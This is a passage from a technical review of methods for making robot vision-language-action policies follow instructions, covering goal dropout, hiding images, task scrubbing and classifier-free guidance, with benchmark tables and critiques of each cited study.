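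*APT* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps the first stage, in which the action network learns without instructions while the vision-language model stays fixed. In the second stage, it doubles the number of action layers, adds the instruction as an input and trains all the action layers together, with none frozen. On a version of the same pick-and-place test, with the vision-language model also trainable in the second stage, pretraining the action network raised success from 88 to 98 per cent with familiar objects, from 56 to 84 with unfamiliar objects and from 66 to 92 with unfamiliar containers.

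Surprisingly, pretraining the action network without instructions helps the policy follow them later. The team's explanation is that an untrained action network learns early to rely on the shortcut of acting from images alone, and sends damaging gradients into the language model. In their account, pretraining teaches the network movement skills first, so it has less to learn from the images once instructions are added. The ablation supports the benefit of pretraining, but not this explanation for it.

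### Results when the instruction or the layout changes

One LIBERO-PRO test changes the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, and another swaps the objects' positions but keeps the instruction. Xu and colleagues ran both in the APT paper, and the table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over the four suites.

| Model | New object named | Objects moved |
|---|---|---|
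| π0 | 0 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 1 | 21 |
| LangForce | 21 | 7 |
| APT, fixed vision-language model | 18 | 20 |
| APT, trainable vision-language model | 28 | 27 |

LangForce does far better than π0.5 when the instruction changes, and worse when the objects move. Most of its gain comes from the Spatial suite, where it scored 48 per cent, compared with 10 to 15 per cent on the other three. APT suggests that tying actions so tightly to language suppresses the visual cues a policy needs to adapt to a new layout. That is possible, but LangForce and π0.5 also differ in their underlying models and training data, and the comparison doesn't include LangForce's own baseline. Anyone adopting an information objective should at least run the moved-objects test before and after.

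BayesVLA's result on the Object suite is similar in size. When the instruction named a new object, it succeeded in 10 per cent of trials, against 1 per cent for π0.5, while both scored about 98 per cent on the original tasks. The success rates on changed instructions are all low. Baseline scores also depend heavily on the set-up. Kondoh and colleagues measured 25 per cent for π0.5 on the same benchmark's changed tasks, so scores from different papers shouldn't be ranked together.

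The theory predicts this low ceiling. Xu and colleagues trained a classifier to guess the instruction from a single frame of the LIBERO-Object demonstrations, and the remaining uncertainty was $1.6 \times 10^{-9}$ nats. That caps the information between action and instruction, both for a likelihood ratio estimated on those recordings and for plain imitation. Any ability to follow a new instruction there therefore has to come from pretraining or other data. Lian and colleagues recommend collecting scenes that allow several tasks as the long-term remedy, and present LangForce as a way to get more out of existing recordings.

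### Training cost

LangForce adds no computation at run time, since the robot uses only the full branch. During training, the model processes each example twice, but both branches start with the image tokens, so it can compute them once and reuse them. Lian and colleagues call the added training time marginal but give no figure. They trained on eight H100 GPUs for 50,000 steps.

BayesVLA's diffusion model needs two training runs, of 400,000 and 200,000 steps, each using only half of the demonstrations. The team advises against updating the prior on a small new dataset with few distinct instructions, because the prior may learn to ignore language again. They suggest that retraining it becomes worthwhile at roughly a thousand trajectories with varied instructions.

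## Goal dropout, and hiding the other inputs instead

BayesVLA and APT train an action network without instructions and add the language later. Goal dropout mixes training with and without the goal in one run. For a random share $p$ of training examples, the builder replaces the goal with a blank, written $\varnothing$, and leaves the state and action unchanged. The loss gives no reason to expect that a policy will depend more on its goal because the goal is sometimes missing.

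### What the masked loss trains

With goal dropout, the behaviour-cloning loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}_p = (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s, g)\right] + p\,\mathbb{E}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s, \varnothing)\right].$$

The goal-conditioned term is the ordinary loss with a smaller weight. The goal-free term is lowest when the policy reproduces $p(a \mid s)$, the distribution of the demonstrators' actions in that state, averaged over goals.

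Ignoring the goal now costs the policy something only in the unmasked examples, so the penalty shrinks from $I(A;G \mid S)$ to

$$(1-p)\,I(A;G \mid S).$$

If one demonstration in twenty goes to the right-hand cup, goal dropout at $p = 0.5$ cuts the penalty for ignoring the goal from 0.199 nats to 0.099. Reweighting the loss to restore the penalty would only recover the original pressure to use the goal.

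If every demonstration goes left, the penalty is zero with or without dropout. The masked examples then train the network to move left from the scene alone, and nothing prevents it from doing the same when an instruction is present. Standard tests may not reveal this. Across 24 RoboCasa tasks, the VLA that Lian and colleagues trained with the instruction masked succeeded in 44.6 per cent of trials, compared with 47.8 per cent for the ordinary one.

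### One policy, with or without a goal

Builders usually adopt goal dropout for other reasons, such as wanting one policy that can also run without a goal. NoMaD, which steers a small wheeled robot from camera images, is the best-known example. Its goal is a photograph of the destination, and a robot searching an unfamiliar building may not have a useful one yet. In *NoMaD*, Sridhar, Shah and colleagues (2023) masked the goal in half of the training examples by blocking attention to the goal's token. At run time, the operator masks the goal for exploration and unmasks it for travel to a known place.

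The combined policy succeeded in 98 per cent of exploration trials and 92 per cent of goal-reaching trials, matching, respectively, a diffusion policy trained only to explore and ViNT, an earlier policy trained only to reach goals. Sridhar and colleagues also show paths sampled from a single viewpoint. Without a goal the paths split in two directions, and with either of two goal images they narrow to one. The policy therefore passes a changed-goal test, though only on a few examples. Navigation recordings probably contain many junctions that robots left in different directions, so training on them already penalised the policy for ignoring the goal.

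Masking worked much less well in a policy that predicts a single path. When the team added it to ViNT, the masked policy explored successfully in 50 per cent of trials and reached goals in known places in 30 per cent, while two systems built on the unmasked ViNT reached such goals in 90 per cent. Without a goal, a single-path policy averages left and right turns and may head for a wall. The team did little tuning of these baselines, so masking may not account for the whole gap.

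A more recent experiment directly compares training with and without goal dropout, though its model predicts human activity rather than controlling a robot. Jun, Nguyen-Truong and colleagues (2026), in *How You Move Tells What You'll Do*, gave their model a clip from a head-mounted camera and a second clip showing the goal, and had it predict the steps between them from 8,472 possible actions. They trained one version normally and another with the goal masked half the time. The table shows the percentage of steps for which the model's top choice was right. In two rows, the model also received the camera's true future path.

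| Test | Normal training | Goal dropout |
|---|---|---|
| Goal shown, camera path given | 33.8 | 34.6 |
| Goal hidden, camera path given | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| Goal shown, no camera path | 20.8 | 23.2 |
| Goal hidden, no camera path | 11.2 | 18.7 |

Dropout did no harm when the goal was available and helped considerably when it was not. With the camera path given, hiding the goal lowered performance by 3.1 points after normal training and by 0.7 after dropout. Without the path, hiding it lowered performance by 9.6 points after normal training and by 4.5 after dropout. That is useful in a model that has to work without goals, but it doesn't show that the model depends more on the goal. The experiment also included no starting clip paired with a different goal.

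Masking can hide parts of a goal too. In *InterPrior*, Xu, Schulter and colleagues (2026) trained a controller for a simulated humanoid with random parts of its goal hidden, such as a hand's target position, an object's pose or the points of contact. The same policy can then accept whichever parts of the goal the user supplies.

### Dropout in preparation for guidance

The other common reason for goal dropout is classifier-free guidance, which at run time exaggerates the difference between the predictions made with and without the goal. Guidance needs a goal-free prediction, and a policy that has never received a blank instruction may respond to one erratically. To train one, *Habilis-$\beta$* (2026) replaces the instruction with a learned blank token in some training examples, and *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates* (2026) drops the instruction in 20 per cent of them. Even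 a well-trained goal-free prediction may be a poor baseline when a scene allows many tasks. Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) suggest in *RoboFollow* that this is why guidance made π0.5 choose wrong targets more often.

Dropout did badly in its clearest test on VLAs. Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with random language dropout and used the resulting model for both predictions that guidance combines. The table compares this model with the official π0.5 checkpoint on the CF-Spatial suite of LIBERO-CF, in percentages of trials.

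| Version | Touched requested object | Touched old object | Completed requested task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official model, no guidance | 39.3 | 61.3 | 24.4 | 56.9 |
| Official model, guidance | 52.0 | 45.3 | 27.3 | 33.3 |
| Dropout-trained model, guidance | 9.5 | 89.3 | 3.7 | 86.5 |

On CF-Long, the dropout-trained model touched the requested object in 34.0 per cent of trials, compared with 51.6 per cent for the official model without guidance. Fang and colleagues conclude that dropout weakens the influence of language and pushes the policy towards acting on vision.

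That explanation is plausible, but the ablation doesn't include the dropout-trained model without guidance, so it can't separate the effect of the training from the effect of guidance on the trained model. It also doesn't include a model fine-tuned the same way without dropout. The result does show that this recipe of dropout followed by guidance performs much worse on LIBERO than applying guidance to the official model.

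The arm completed the old task in 86.5 per cent of trials, far more than the official model did. This suggests that the predictions with and without the instruction had become almost identical, leaving guidance with almost nothing to amplify. LIBERO's recordings make that likely, because in most of its scenes the average behaviour is to do the one trained task. If guidance had exaggerated a large, meaningless difference between the predictions, the arm should often have moved erratically and completed no task.

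A builder who needs dropout should therefore test all four combinations of training with or without dropout and acting with or without guidance, using the same fine-tuning recipe for each. If the dropout-trained model doesn't respond to changed goals even without guidance, a different guidance scale is unlikely to fix the problem.

### Hiding the images

If the scene reveals the task, hiding the scene is more promising than hiding the goal. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of kitchen recordings that end with a closed oven and workshop recordings that end with a lifted hammer. If the builder hides the room in a share $r$ of the examples, a policy that ignores its instruction has to guess in those examples, which adds 0.693 nats of loss each time, or $0.693r$ on average. Goal dropout adds no penalty for ignoring the instruction in these recordings.

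However, ignoring the instruction still doesn't raise the loss on examples where the room is visible. The network could learn to read the instruction only when the image is missing, so experiments are needed to determine whether it also reads the instruction when the image is present.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) hid the images completely during a pretraining stage. They cut 9,560 recorded robot episodes into short movements, used a vision-language model to describe each one, and had people check the descriptions. This left 33,116 segments with instructions such as "lower the object downward toward the target". A VLA with 1 billion parameters learned to produce each movement from only the instruction and the robot's joint readings. They then fine-tuned it on ordinary demonstrations with images.

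Their real-robot tasks were to press one of four buttons, put a book in one of three places on a shelf, and put a drink in one of nine cells. The starting scene was the same for every target, so only the instruction identified the right one. Each model had 20 trials per task.

| Pretraining | Average success, per cent |
|---|---|
| None | 38.3 |
| With images | 48.3 |
| Without images | 81.7 |
| Both kinds mixed | 83.3 |

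Pretraining on the same segments produced a far larger gain with the images removed than with them included. Average success on the standard LIBERO tasks also rose, from 92.85 per cent without pretraining to 95.30 per cent with image-free pretraining. The real-robot scores don't separate wrong targets from clumsy handling, so some of the gain may come from better movement. All the targets had also appeared in fine-tuning, in scenes where the instruction mattered, so the experiment doesn't show that image-free pretraining can overcome a scene shortcut in the fine-tuning data.

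Lin and colleagues found some direct evidence that images can override instructions. They trained a policy normally on short directional movements, then changed the image while keeping the instruction fixed. The arm moved in the instructed direction in 98 per cent of cases with the usual image and 63 per cent with no image. With an image from a recording of the opposite movement, it did so in only 35 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

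### Scrubbing the cues that reveal the task

Hiding whole images also hides what the robot needs to find the object. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, try to suppress only the part of the visual signal that identifies the task. Their method, task scrubbing, adds a small classifier that receives the average of the image tokens and learns to guess which task the recording shows. Between the classifier and the visual layers, the algorithm reverses the sign of the gradient. The classifier therefore reduces its loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}$, while the visual layers change in the direction that raises it:

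$$\min_{\text{visual layers}} \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{action}} - w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}.$$

The weight $w$ sets the strength of the effect. If the visual encoder is frozen, the team adds a small trainable layer after it. The extra computation is negligible.

To test it, Gerigk and colleagues gave two tasks different visual cues in training, then paired each task's instruction with the other task's cue. In LIBERO the cue was the camera's viewpoint. In RoboTwin the robot had to place a cube on a mat to the left or right, and the cue was a brown or white background. The table gives percentages before and after scrubbing, averaged over three training runs.

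| Test and model | Success, cues crossed | Followed the cue, cues crossed | Success, trained pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO, SmolVLA | 10 → 73 | 0 → 0 | 62 → 74 |
| LIBERO, π0 | 0 → 48 | 99 → 0 | 70 → 69 |
| LIBERO, π0.5 | 0 → 28 | 100 → 28 | 66 → 45 |
| RoboTwin, SmolVLA | 5 → 86 | 0 → 0 | 98 → 95 |
| RoboTwin, π0 | 0 → 62 | 100 → 0 | 94 → 85 |
| RoboTwin, π0.5 | 0 → 39 | 100 → 39 | 97 → 57 |

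On LIBERO, scrubbing took π0 from always following the viewpoint to never following it, with no real loss on the trained pairing and no new demonstrations. The method is much less dependable on π0.5. In one of the three LIBERO runs, the policy still followed the cue in about 90 per cent of trials, and scrubbing reduced ordinary success by 21 points on LIBERO and 40 on RoboTwin. SmolVLA, a small VLA, never followed the cue even before scrubbing, so its gains must come from some other kind of robustness.

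A real two-armed robot had to put a cup on the left or right target, and in training both the cup's colour and a towel in the background indicated the correct one. A SmolVLA variant with an older vision-language model failed every crossed trial by following these cues. After scrubbing, it succeeded in all 40 crossed trials, and its success rate on the trained pairing was 97.5 per cent, compared with 100 per cent without it. The team trained only one model per condition for this experiment.

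The name "scrubbing" is a little misleading, because a linear probe could still identify the task from the image features after training. Gerigk and colleagues think the reversed gradient keeps changing how the features encode the task, which makes them unreliable during training, so the policy learns to rely on the instruction instead. This would also explain how the loss can favour the instruction even when every training scene has only one task.

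The classifier can't distinguish an irrelevant cue, such as the viewpoint, from an object that the robot needs to see. In the kitchen and workshop recordings, the oven and the hammer identify the task, so scrubbing would penalise the visual layers for representing them clearly. The published tests mostly avoid this problem because each involves only two tasks with nearly the same objects.

The method also needs task labels, and the right value of $w$ ranged from 0.175 to 12 across models and settings. Gerigk and colleagues chose it from a single training run, partly based on success with the cues crossed, so their scores may be somewhat inflated. Anyone using the method would need a changed-goal test to tune $w$, and they have not found a way to choose it from ordinary performance alone.

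### Dropping whichever input dominates

A builder may not know in advance which input to hide. Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, use the network's attention to choose. At each training step they measure how much attention goes to language, images and motor currents. At the next step they take a random portion of the examples and blank the input that received the most attention. This portion rises to 60 per cent during training and returns to zero by the end. A small extra loss term encourages an even split of attention.

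They tested six tasks on a real two-armed robot, with five trials each. Under normal conditions the ordinary policy succeeded in 14 of 30 trials and the new one in 15, although the new one failed all five trials of closing a zipper, where the ordinary one had succeeded in three. When they blanked all the cameras for a random 10 per cent of action chunks, the ordinary policy succeeded in 2 trials and the new one in 15. A version that dropped a randomly chosen input and lacked the extra loss term succeeded in only 4 trials under normal conditions. Because that version changed both the choice of input and the loss, we can't tell from this experiment how much the choice of input mattered.

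These trials tested what happens when the policy loses sight, and none of them changed the instruction. The task is also fairly obvious from each scene, since a zipper that starts open needs closing. Attention on language did end at 29 per cent, in a policy that would otherwise attend mostly to images, but that is weak evidence that a new instruction would redirect the arm. Gerigk and colleagues tried penalising attention to images as an alternative to scrubbing. By their internal measure, language then supplied more than 90 per cent of the influence on the action's representation in every model. Yet when the instruction and viewpoint conflicted, π0 still followed the viewpoint in 68 per cent of trials and π0.5 in 79 per cent.

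## Classifier-free guidance at run time

A builder can also strengthen the goal's effect after training by using classifier-free guidance, which queries the policy twice at each decision, once with the goal and once without it. In its simplest form, it doesn't change the policy's weights, so a builder can turn it on for one run and off for the next.

### From Bayes' rule to the guidance formula

Guidance starts from Bayes' rule, which BayesVLA also uses to write the policy as a goal-free policy times a likelihood:

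$$\pi(a \mid s,g) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,p(g \mid s,a).$$

Guidance raises the likelihood to a power $w$, the guidance scale. The likelihood is proportional to $\pi(a \mid s,g)/\pi(a \mid s)$, so nobody has to train a classifier to estimate it, and the guided policy is

$$\pi_w(a \mid s,g) \propto \pi(a \mid s)\,p(g \mid s,a)^w \propto \pi(a \mid s)^{1-w}\,\pi(a \mid s,g)^{w}.$$

At $w = 0$ this is the goal-free policy, at $w = 1$ the ordinary one, and above 1 the goal counts for more than it did in training. Taking logarithms gives, up to a constant,

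$$\log \pi_w = \log \pi(a \mid s) + w\left[\log \pi(a \mid s,g) - \log \pi(a \mid s)\right].$$

The pattern is $x_\varnothing + w(x_g - x_\varnothing)$, where $x_g$ is a prediction made with the goal and $x_\varnothing$ one made without it. It carries over to each kind of output a policy may have:

- A policy that chooses among action tokens gives each token a logit, which is its log-probability plus a constant. The formula applies to logits exactly.
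- A diffusion policy predicts the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a partly noised action. Taking the gradient of the equation above gives the same formula for scores. Many networks predict the noise instead, which is a fixed multiple of the score at each noise level, so nothing changes.
- For a flow policy with $a_\tau = (1-\tau)z + \tau a$ and Gaussian noise $z$, the velocity is $a_\tau/\tau$ plus $(1-\tau)/\tau$ times the score. The first term is the same with and without the goal, and the weights $1-w$ and $w$ add up to 1, so the formula holds for velocities too.
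- For finished action chunks, the formula is exact only if the two distributions are bell curves of equal width. The guided distribution is then another bell curve of that width, centred on the extrapolated point.

Guidance on scores or velocities is also approximate. *CFG-Policy* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the combined score is correct at each noise level, but that the sharpened distributions at successive levels need not belong to one consistent noising process. The sampler therefore draws only approximately from $\pi_w$.

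### Past the cup

In the cups example, suppose one demonstration in twenty goes to the right-hand cup. A goal-free network trained with squared error predicts the average action, −0.9. Given the goal "right", the network predicts +0.1, which is a large change but leaves the gripper near the middle. Guidance at $w = 1.5$ gives

$$-0.9 + 1.5 \times (0.1 + 0.9) = +0.6,$$

much closer to the cup at +1. At $w = 3$ the result is +2.1, more than a full unit past it. A scale of 1.9 would land exactly on the cup, but only for this pair of predictions.

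Guidance also makes the action for the familiar goal less accurate. If the network correctly predicts −1 for "left", guidance moves the action to −1.05 at $w = 1.5$ and −1.2 at $w = 3$. The error can be larger for a policy that already follows its goal. With evenly split demonstrations, the goal-free average is 0, so if the network correctly predicts +1 for "right", guidance at $w = 1.5$ sends the gripper to +1.5.

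A policy that outputs probabilities over the two moves doesn't have this problem. If the goal-free policy goes right 5 per cent of the time and the goal-conditioned policy 55 per cent, guidance raises the probability of going right to 85 per cent at $w = 1.5$ and 99.8 per cent at $w = 3$, and every action still goes to one of the cups. Extrapolating finished chunks from a flow policy is riskier. If the goal-free run samples the left-hand cup and the conditioned run the right-hand one, the result at $w = 1.5$ is +2. In practice the robot looks again after each chunk and can correct some of the error.

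### Early use, and an early warning

BESO (Reuss et al., 2023) was an early use of guidance in goal-conditioned diffusion policies. It learned a goal-conditioned and a goal-free policy together from recordings of play and combined them when sampling. *Enhancing Diffusion Policy with Classifier-Free Guidance for Temporal Robotic Tasks* (Lu, Wang et al., 2025) builds on BESO and credits guidance with making BESO's behaviour more goal-directed.

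Also in 2023, Pearce, Rashid and colleagues warned in *Imitating Human Behaviour with Diffusion Models* that guidance can mislead an agent that acts many times in a row. They guided on the observation, and this favours actions distinctive to that observation over the ones people usually take.

The same reasoning applies to goals. Suppose "left" and "right" are equally common, and every "left" demonstration starts by moving forward, as do 90 per cent of the "right" ones. The other 10 per cent swing wide to the right. The probability that the goal is "right" is 100 per cent after a wide swing and 47 per cent after a forward move. Told to go right, the ordinary policy swings wide in 10 per cent of runs, and the guided policy does so in 33 per cent at $w = 3$. Unlike an image generator, which produces one picture and stops, a robot then has to choose its next action from wherever the wide swing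 took it, and few demonstrations pass through there.

### Counterfactual action guidance

Fang and colleagues call their adaptation of guidance to VLAs counterfactual action guidance. They reason that when a scene strongly suggests one task, the goal-free factor in Bayes' rule outweighs the likelihood, so the likelihood needs more weight. They apply the formula to finished action chunks, so the method works with both flow policies and OpenVLA-OFT's regression.

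The training-free version gets the goal-free chunk by running the VLA a second time without the instruction. The trained version gets it from a separate copy of the model, which the team fine-tuned on the same demonstrations with the language removed. Using a separate copy avoids the erratic response a VLA may give to a missing instruction, and it lets the main policy train without the language dropout that was so harmful in the team's ablation.

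The table shows LIBERO-CF results as percentages averaged over its four suites. Each cell gives the scores without guidance, with the training-free version, and with the trained version, in that order.

| Model | Touched requested object | Completed requested task | Completed old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 / 5.8 / 11.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 / 31.9 / 37.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
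| π0.5 | 30.8 / 40.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 / 39.7 / 41.0 | 13.8 / 19.5 / 17.1 | 39.3 / 42.6 / 31.1 |

π0.5 gained the most. With the trained branch it touched the requested object in 46.3 per cent of trials, up from 30.8, and completed the requested task in 21.7 per cent, up from 13.2. Still, guidance was much better at interrupting the old task than at producing the new one. π0.5's rate of completing the old task fell by 24.7 points while its success on the new one rose by 8.5. For π0 the old task lost 19.2 points and the new one gained 0.8. In many of the remaining runs the robot completed neither task, which is safer than doing the wrong one but doesn't help the person who gave the instruction.

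On objects absent from fine-tuning, the trained version raised the rate at which π0.5 touched the requested object from 20.7 to 36.4 per cent, and its success rate from 6.9 to 10.3 per cent. The goal-free copy doesn't need full fine-tuning. When only a small set of added weights was trained, the success rate on CF-Spatial was 27.7 per cent, against 31.6 per cent with full fine-tuning, and the two were about equal on CF-Long.

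Raising the scale steadily reduced the policy's tendency to do the old task, but too high a scale made the handling less accurate, as the cups arithmetic would suggest. Fang and colleagues settled on 1.5 for π0, π0.5 and X-VLA, and 3.0 for OpenVLA-OFT. OpenVLA-OFT's actions depend more on the scene, so its two predictions probably lie closer together and need a larger scale to produce the same shift.

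The team also tested π0.5 with the trained branch on a real arm. With guidance, the robot on average went for the requested object in 9.4 per cent more trials, and its success rate rose by 17.2 points. In one scene the familiar task was to pick up a roll of tape. When told to pick up the mustard or the Pringles instead, the unguided robot went for the right object in 14 of 20 trials and picked it up in 5. With guidance it went for the right object every time and picked it up in 10.

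The three identical cups were harder. Told to take the left cup, the robot still went to the middle one in 7 of 10 trials with guidance, against 8 without. Told to take the right cup, it went to the middle one in 5 trials with guidance and 7 without. Guidance did not reduce success on familiar tasks. Across the four scenes in which the robot had to choose among drinks, household objects, cups or cans, it completed the familiar task in 36 of 40 trials with guidance and 34 without.

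Fang and colleagues then varied the number of demonstrations for four changed tasks: taking the left cup, taking the right cup, putting a cup on a plate and putting it in a basket. The table gives total successes out of 40 trials.

| Demonstrations of each changed task | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 1 | 8 | 20 |
| 2 | 22 | 30 |

With guidance, the policy did about as well with one demonstration as it did with two and no guidance. With no demonstrations, all of its successes were on the plate task, and it never succeeded on the other three, with or without guidance. According to the paper, guidance can't create a skill the policy lacks.

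Both versions run their two predictions in parallel. The time to produce a 15-step chunk rose from 80 milliseconds to 127 for the training-free version and 133 for the trained one. The trained version also needs a second model in memory, which raises memory use from 8.5 gigabytes to 16.5, and about three hours of fine-tuning on eight H100 GPUs for LIBERO.

### The price on familiar tasks

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, reran the training-free version on π0.5 at the recommended scale of 1.5 and included the tasks the policy already knew. They count a trial as reaching the requested object if the gripper first closes at that object, a stricter test than touching it. The table gives percentages without and with guidance.

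| Test | Reached requested object | Completed task |
|---|---|---|
| Original LIBERO tasks | not given | 96.7 → 87.7 |
| LIBERO-Plus, altered layouts | 94.5 → 94.6 | 85.8 → 75.9 |
| LIBERO-PRO, objects moved | 62.6 → 61.1 | 31.7 → 29.6 |
| LIBERO-PRO, new instruction | 44.6 → 47.7 | 29.6 → 32.1 |
| LIBERO-CF, three suites | 17.7 → 24.7 | 12.3 → 17.9 |

The re-run confirms the gain on changed goals. On the three LIBERO-CF suites, success rose by 5.6 points with the training-free version and by 6.7 with a trained branch that Fang and colleagues supplied. On the original tasks, success fell by 9 points across 2,000 runs with guidance and 2,000 without, a drop far too large to be chance. With a gain of 5.6 points and a loss of 9, training-free guidance raises overall success only if more than about 60 per cent of the instructions are changed goals of the LIBERO-CF kind.

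In the layout test, the gripper closed on the right object as often with guidance as without it, but the robot's task completion rate fell by 10 percentage points. Guidance seems to have worsened the robot's handling of objects without affecting which one it chose, as overshooting would. Setting $w$ to 1 whenever the policy learned the instruction in the current scene can reduce this loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested only the training-free version on the original tasks, while Fang and colleagues used the trained version on a real robot, which kept its familiar skills. The two findings are therefore compatible, and keeping familiar skills may by itself justify the extra memory a trained goal-free branch needs. But nobody has yet compared the two versions on the same familiar tasks.

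Guidance also amplifies every effect the instruction has on the policy, including mistaken ones. In the test with moved objects, π0.5 reached the alphabet soup in 21 of 50 trials without guidance and in 5 with it. Most of the time the gripper closed on the butter, which now stood where the soup had been in training. The policy had learned to associate the word "soup" with a location as well as an object, and guidance strengthened both associations. The team's remedy, pathway-separated guidance, amplifies only part of the instruction's effect.

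Papers define the guidance scale differently, so a scale copied from one paper may need converting before it is used in another's formula. Zhang and colleagues write guidance as $v + w(v - v_\varnothing)$, where $w = 0$ is the ordinary policy. Their scale is one less than the equivalent scale in Fang and colleagues' form, so 1.5 in Fang and colleagues' form corresponds to 0.5 in this one.

### Residual semantic steering

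*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* combines guidance with extra training on reworded instructions, a method it calls residual semantic steering. A language model rewrites each instruction in several ways, and the training loss averages over the rewordings. The guidance uses the usual formula, and the paper describes this as subtracting the robot's "visual instinct" from its decision.

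With the guidance half alone, π0's success on LIBERO with a blank instruction rises from 25.2 to 63.4 per cent, and π0.5's from 50 to 70.5. Guidance can't be the cause of these gains, because with a blank instruction the conditioned and goal-free passes receive the same input and make the same prediction, so the formula returns that prediction at any guidance scale.

The most likely cause is a difference in training. The paper plots a separate training curve for each variant, so the guided models have their own weights. It describes the goal-free pass as one with null text, but gives little detail on how the network learns to make it. If training included blank instructions, as goal dropout does, the network would have learned the usual behaviour in each scene and would repeat it whenever the instruction was missing.

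The paper's sweep of the scale supports this reading. At a scale of 1.05, where guidance hardly changes the action, the guided π0.5 succeeded in 70 per cent of runs with a blank instruction, and its success rate stayed between 68.8 and 70.5 per cent up to a scale of 3. Averaged over all nine instruction tests, which included shuffled and partly masked words, almost all of the gain was also present at 1.05. The unguided π0.5 averaged 75.9 per cent, the guided one averaged 84.3 at 1.05, and the best scale reached 84.8.

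As with the generic command "do something", the gain came from suites where the scene identifies the task. With a blank instruction, the π0 variant's success rose from 41.2 to 95.4 per cent on the Object suite but only from 4.6 to 6.8 on the Goal suite, so it had become better at inferring the task from the scene. However, the paper warns of the reverse problem, that a steered policy may hesitate when an instruction is vague.

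In the same sweep, guidance lowered π0's success on ordinary instructions from 94.2 per cent to 90.7 at a scale of 1.5 and 82.0 at 3. The π0.5 variant barely changed, from 97.5 per cent at 1.05 to 96.5 at 3. Zhang and colleagues saw a 9-point loss at 1.5 with the released π0.5, so training with blank instructions may have given the sweep's variant a better goal-free prediction. It is unclear why π0 didn't benefit in the same way.

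Most of the paper's tests keep the original task, but one requires new combinations of familiar objects and goals. The team removed two tasks from the Goal suite, trained π0.5 on the rest, and then trained it briefly on the missing two. The table gives the percentage success rate on those two tasks.

| Version | After 10 steps | After 100 steps | After 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 27 | 31 | 91 |
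| With guidance | 17 | 29 | 98 |
| With rewordings | 28 | 42 | 97 |
| With both | 31 | 31 | 97 |

Guidance alone averaged 48.0 per cent over the three stages, against 49.7 for the ordinary model. Because the suite's tasks share one scene, the goal-free prediction is a blend of the tasks the model already knows. After ten training steps on the new tasks, the conditioned prediction is still largely a guess, so there is no reason to expect that extrapolating from the goal-free prediction through it will lead to the new goal. By 1,000 steps the model has learned both tasks, and guidance may then help a little.

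Zhang and colleagues' tests give better evidence for the complete method. On LIBERO-PRO, with a new instruction in a familiar scene, the residual-steering model reached the requested object in 58.8 per cent of trials and completed the task in 37.1 per cent, the best result of the ten policies compared. π0.5 reached the object in 44.6 per cent and completed the task in 29.6 per cent. But the residual-steering model had both the rewordings and the different training, so its lead can't be credited to guidance.

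### When the two predictions are nearly the same

Zhan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Velocity Steering for World Action Models*, found that the instruction can have little effect on a flow policy's velocity. They tested Fast-WAM, which learns to predict video as well as actions, on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0. To get a nearly goal-free prediction, they averaged the encodings of 8,192 training instructions and used the average in place of the real instruction. The velocities predicted with the real and average instructions had a cosine similarity of about 0.94 to 0.95, so if the two are equally long, their difference is only about a third as long as either.

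This is partly because most of the velocity does the same thing under every goal, carrying random noise towards a sensible action. Even when the robot should stay still, the sampler needs a nonzero velocity because it starts from noise. Classifier-free guidance preserves this shared part in full because its weights add up to 1. Subtracting some of the goal-free velocity from the conditioned one to correct for bias also removes some of the shared motion, and Zhan and colleagues found that strong subtraction damages the action.

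They therefore subtract only the component of the reference perpendicular to the conditioned velocity, and only a small amount of it. In one sweep of 1,000 trials, the corrected policy succeeded in 92.7 per cent and the ordinary one in 92.1. The standard error of each figure is about 0.9 points, and the gains did not grow steadily with the strength of the correction. Choosing the best strength for each task in hindsight would have given 94.5 per cent, but a rule that chose the strength during the run reached only 92.5.

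The team also tried using the correction only in training, to give more weight to the examples it would change most. Average success rose from 91.9 to 92.6 per cent over 10,000 trials. On LIBERO-Plus, the models trained this way scored up to 2.9 points higher on the hardest instructions but 2 to 3 points lower on the easiest ones.

None of these scores measures whether the robot obeys a new goal. Zhan and colleagues replaced the instruction with one from another task, and the robot still completed the original task in 25.1 per cent of randomised RoboTwin scenes, 64 per cent of LIBERO Object trials and 3 per cent of LIBERO Goal trials. They ran this test on the released model without any correction, so it shows a scene shortcut but not whether velocity steering reduces it.

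### Guidance on time, reward or obstacles

Gains from guidance reported in robot papers may come from guiding on something other than a goal. Lu and colleagues, for example, guide on elapsed time. Their humanoid robot tightens a screw with a ratchet and must then pull its arm back, but an ordinary diffusion policy often keeps turning because the scene looks the same after every turn. They train one model that receives a count of the steps so far and another that doesn't, and give the first more weight as the expected end approaches. Success rose from 55.6 to 83.2 per cent, and unnecessary turns fell from 2.6 to 0.3 per run. The task was the same in every run, so a policy that ignored its goal could have done just as well.

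Ding and colleagues combine a policy that explores with one that has learned from rewards. They keep the scale between 0 and 1, which blends the two policies without exaggerating the difference between them. This raised the scores of two reinforcement-learning algorithms on simulated walking and running tasks, where the policy receives no goal.

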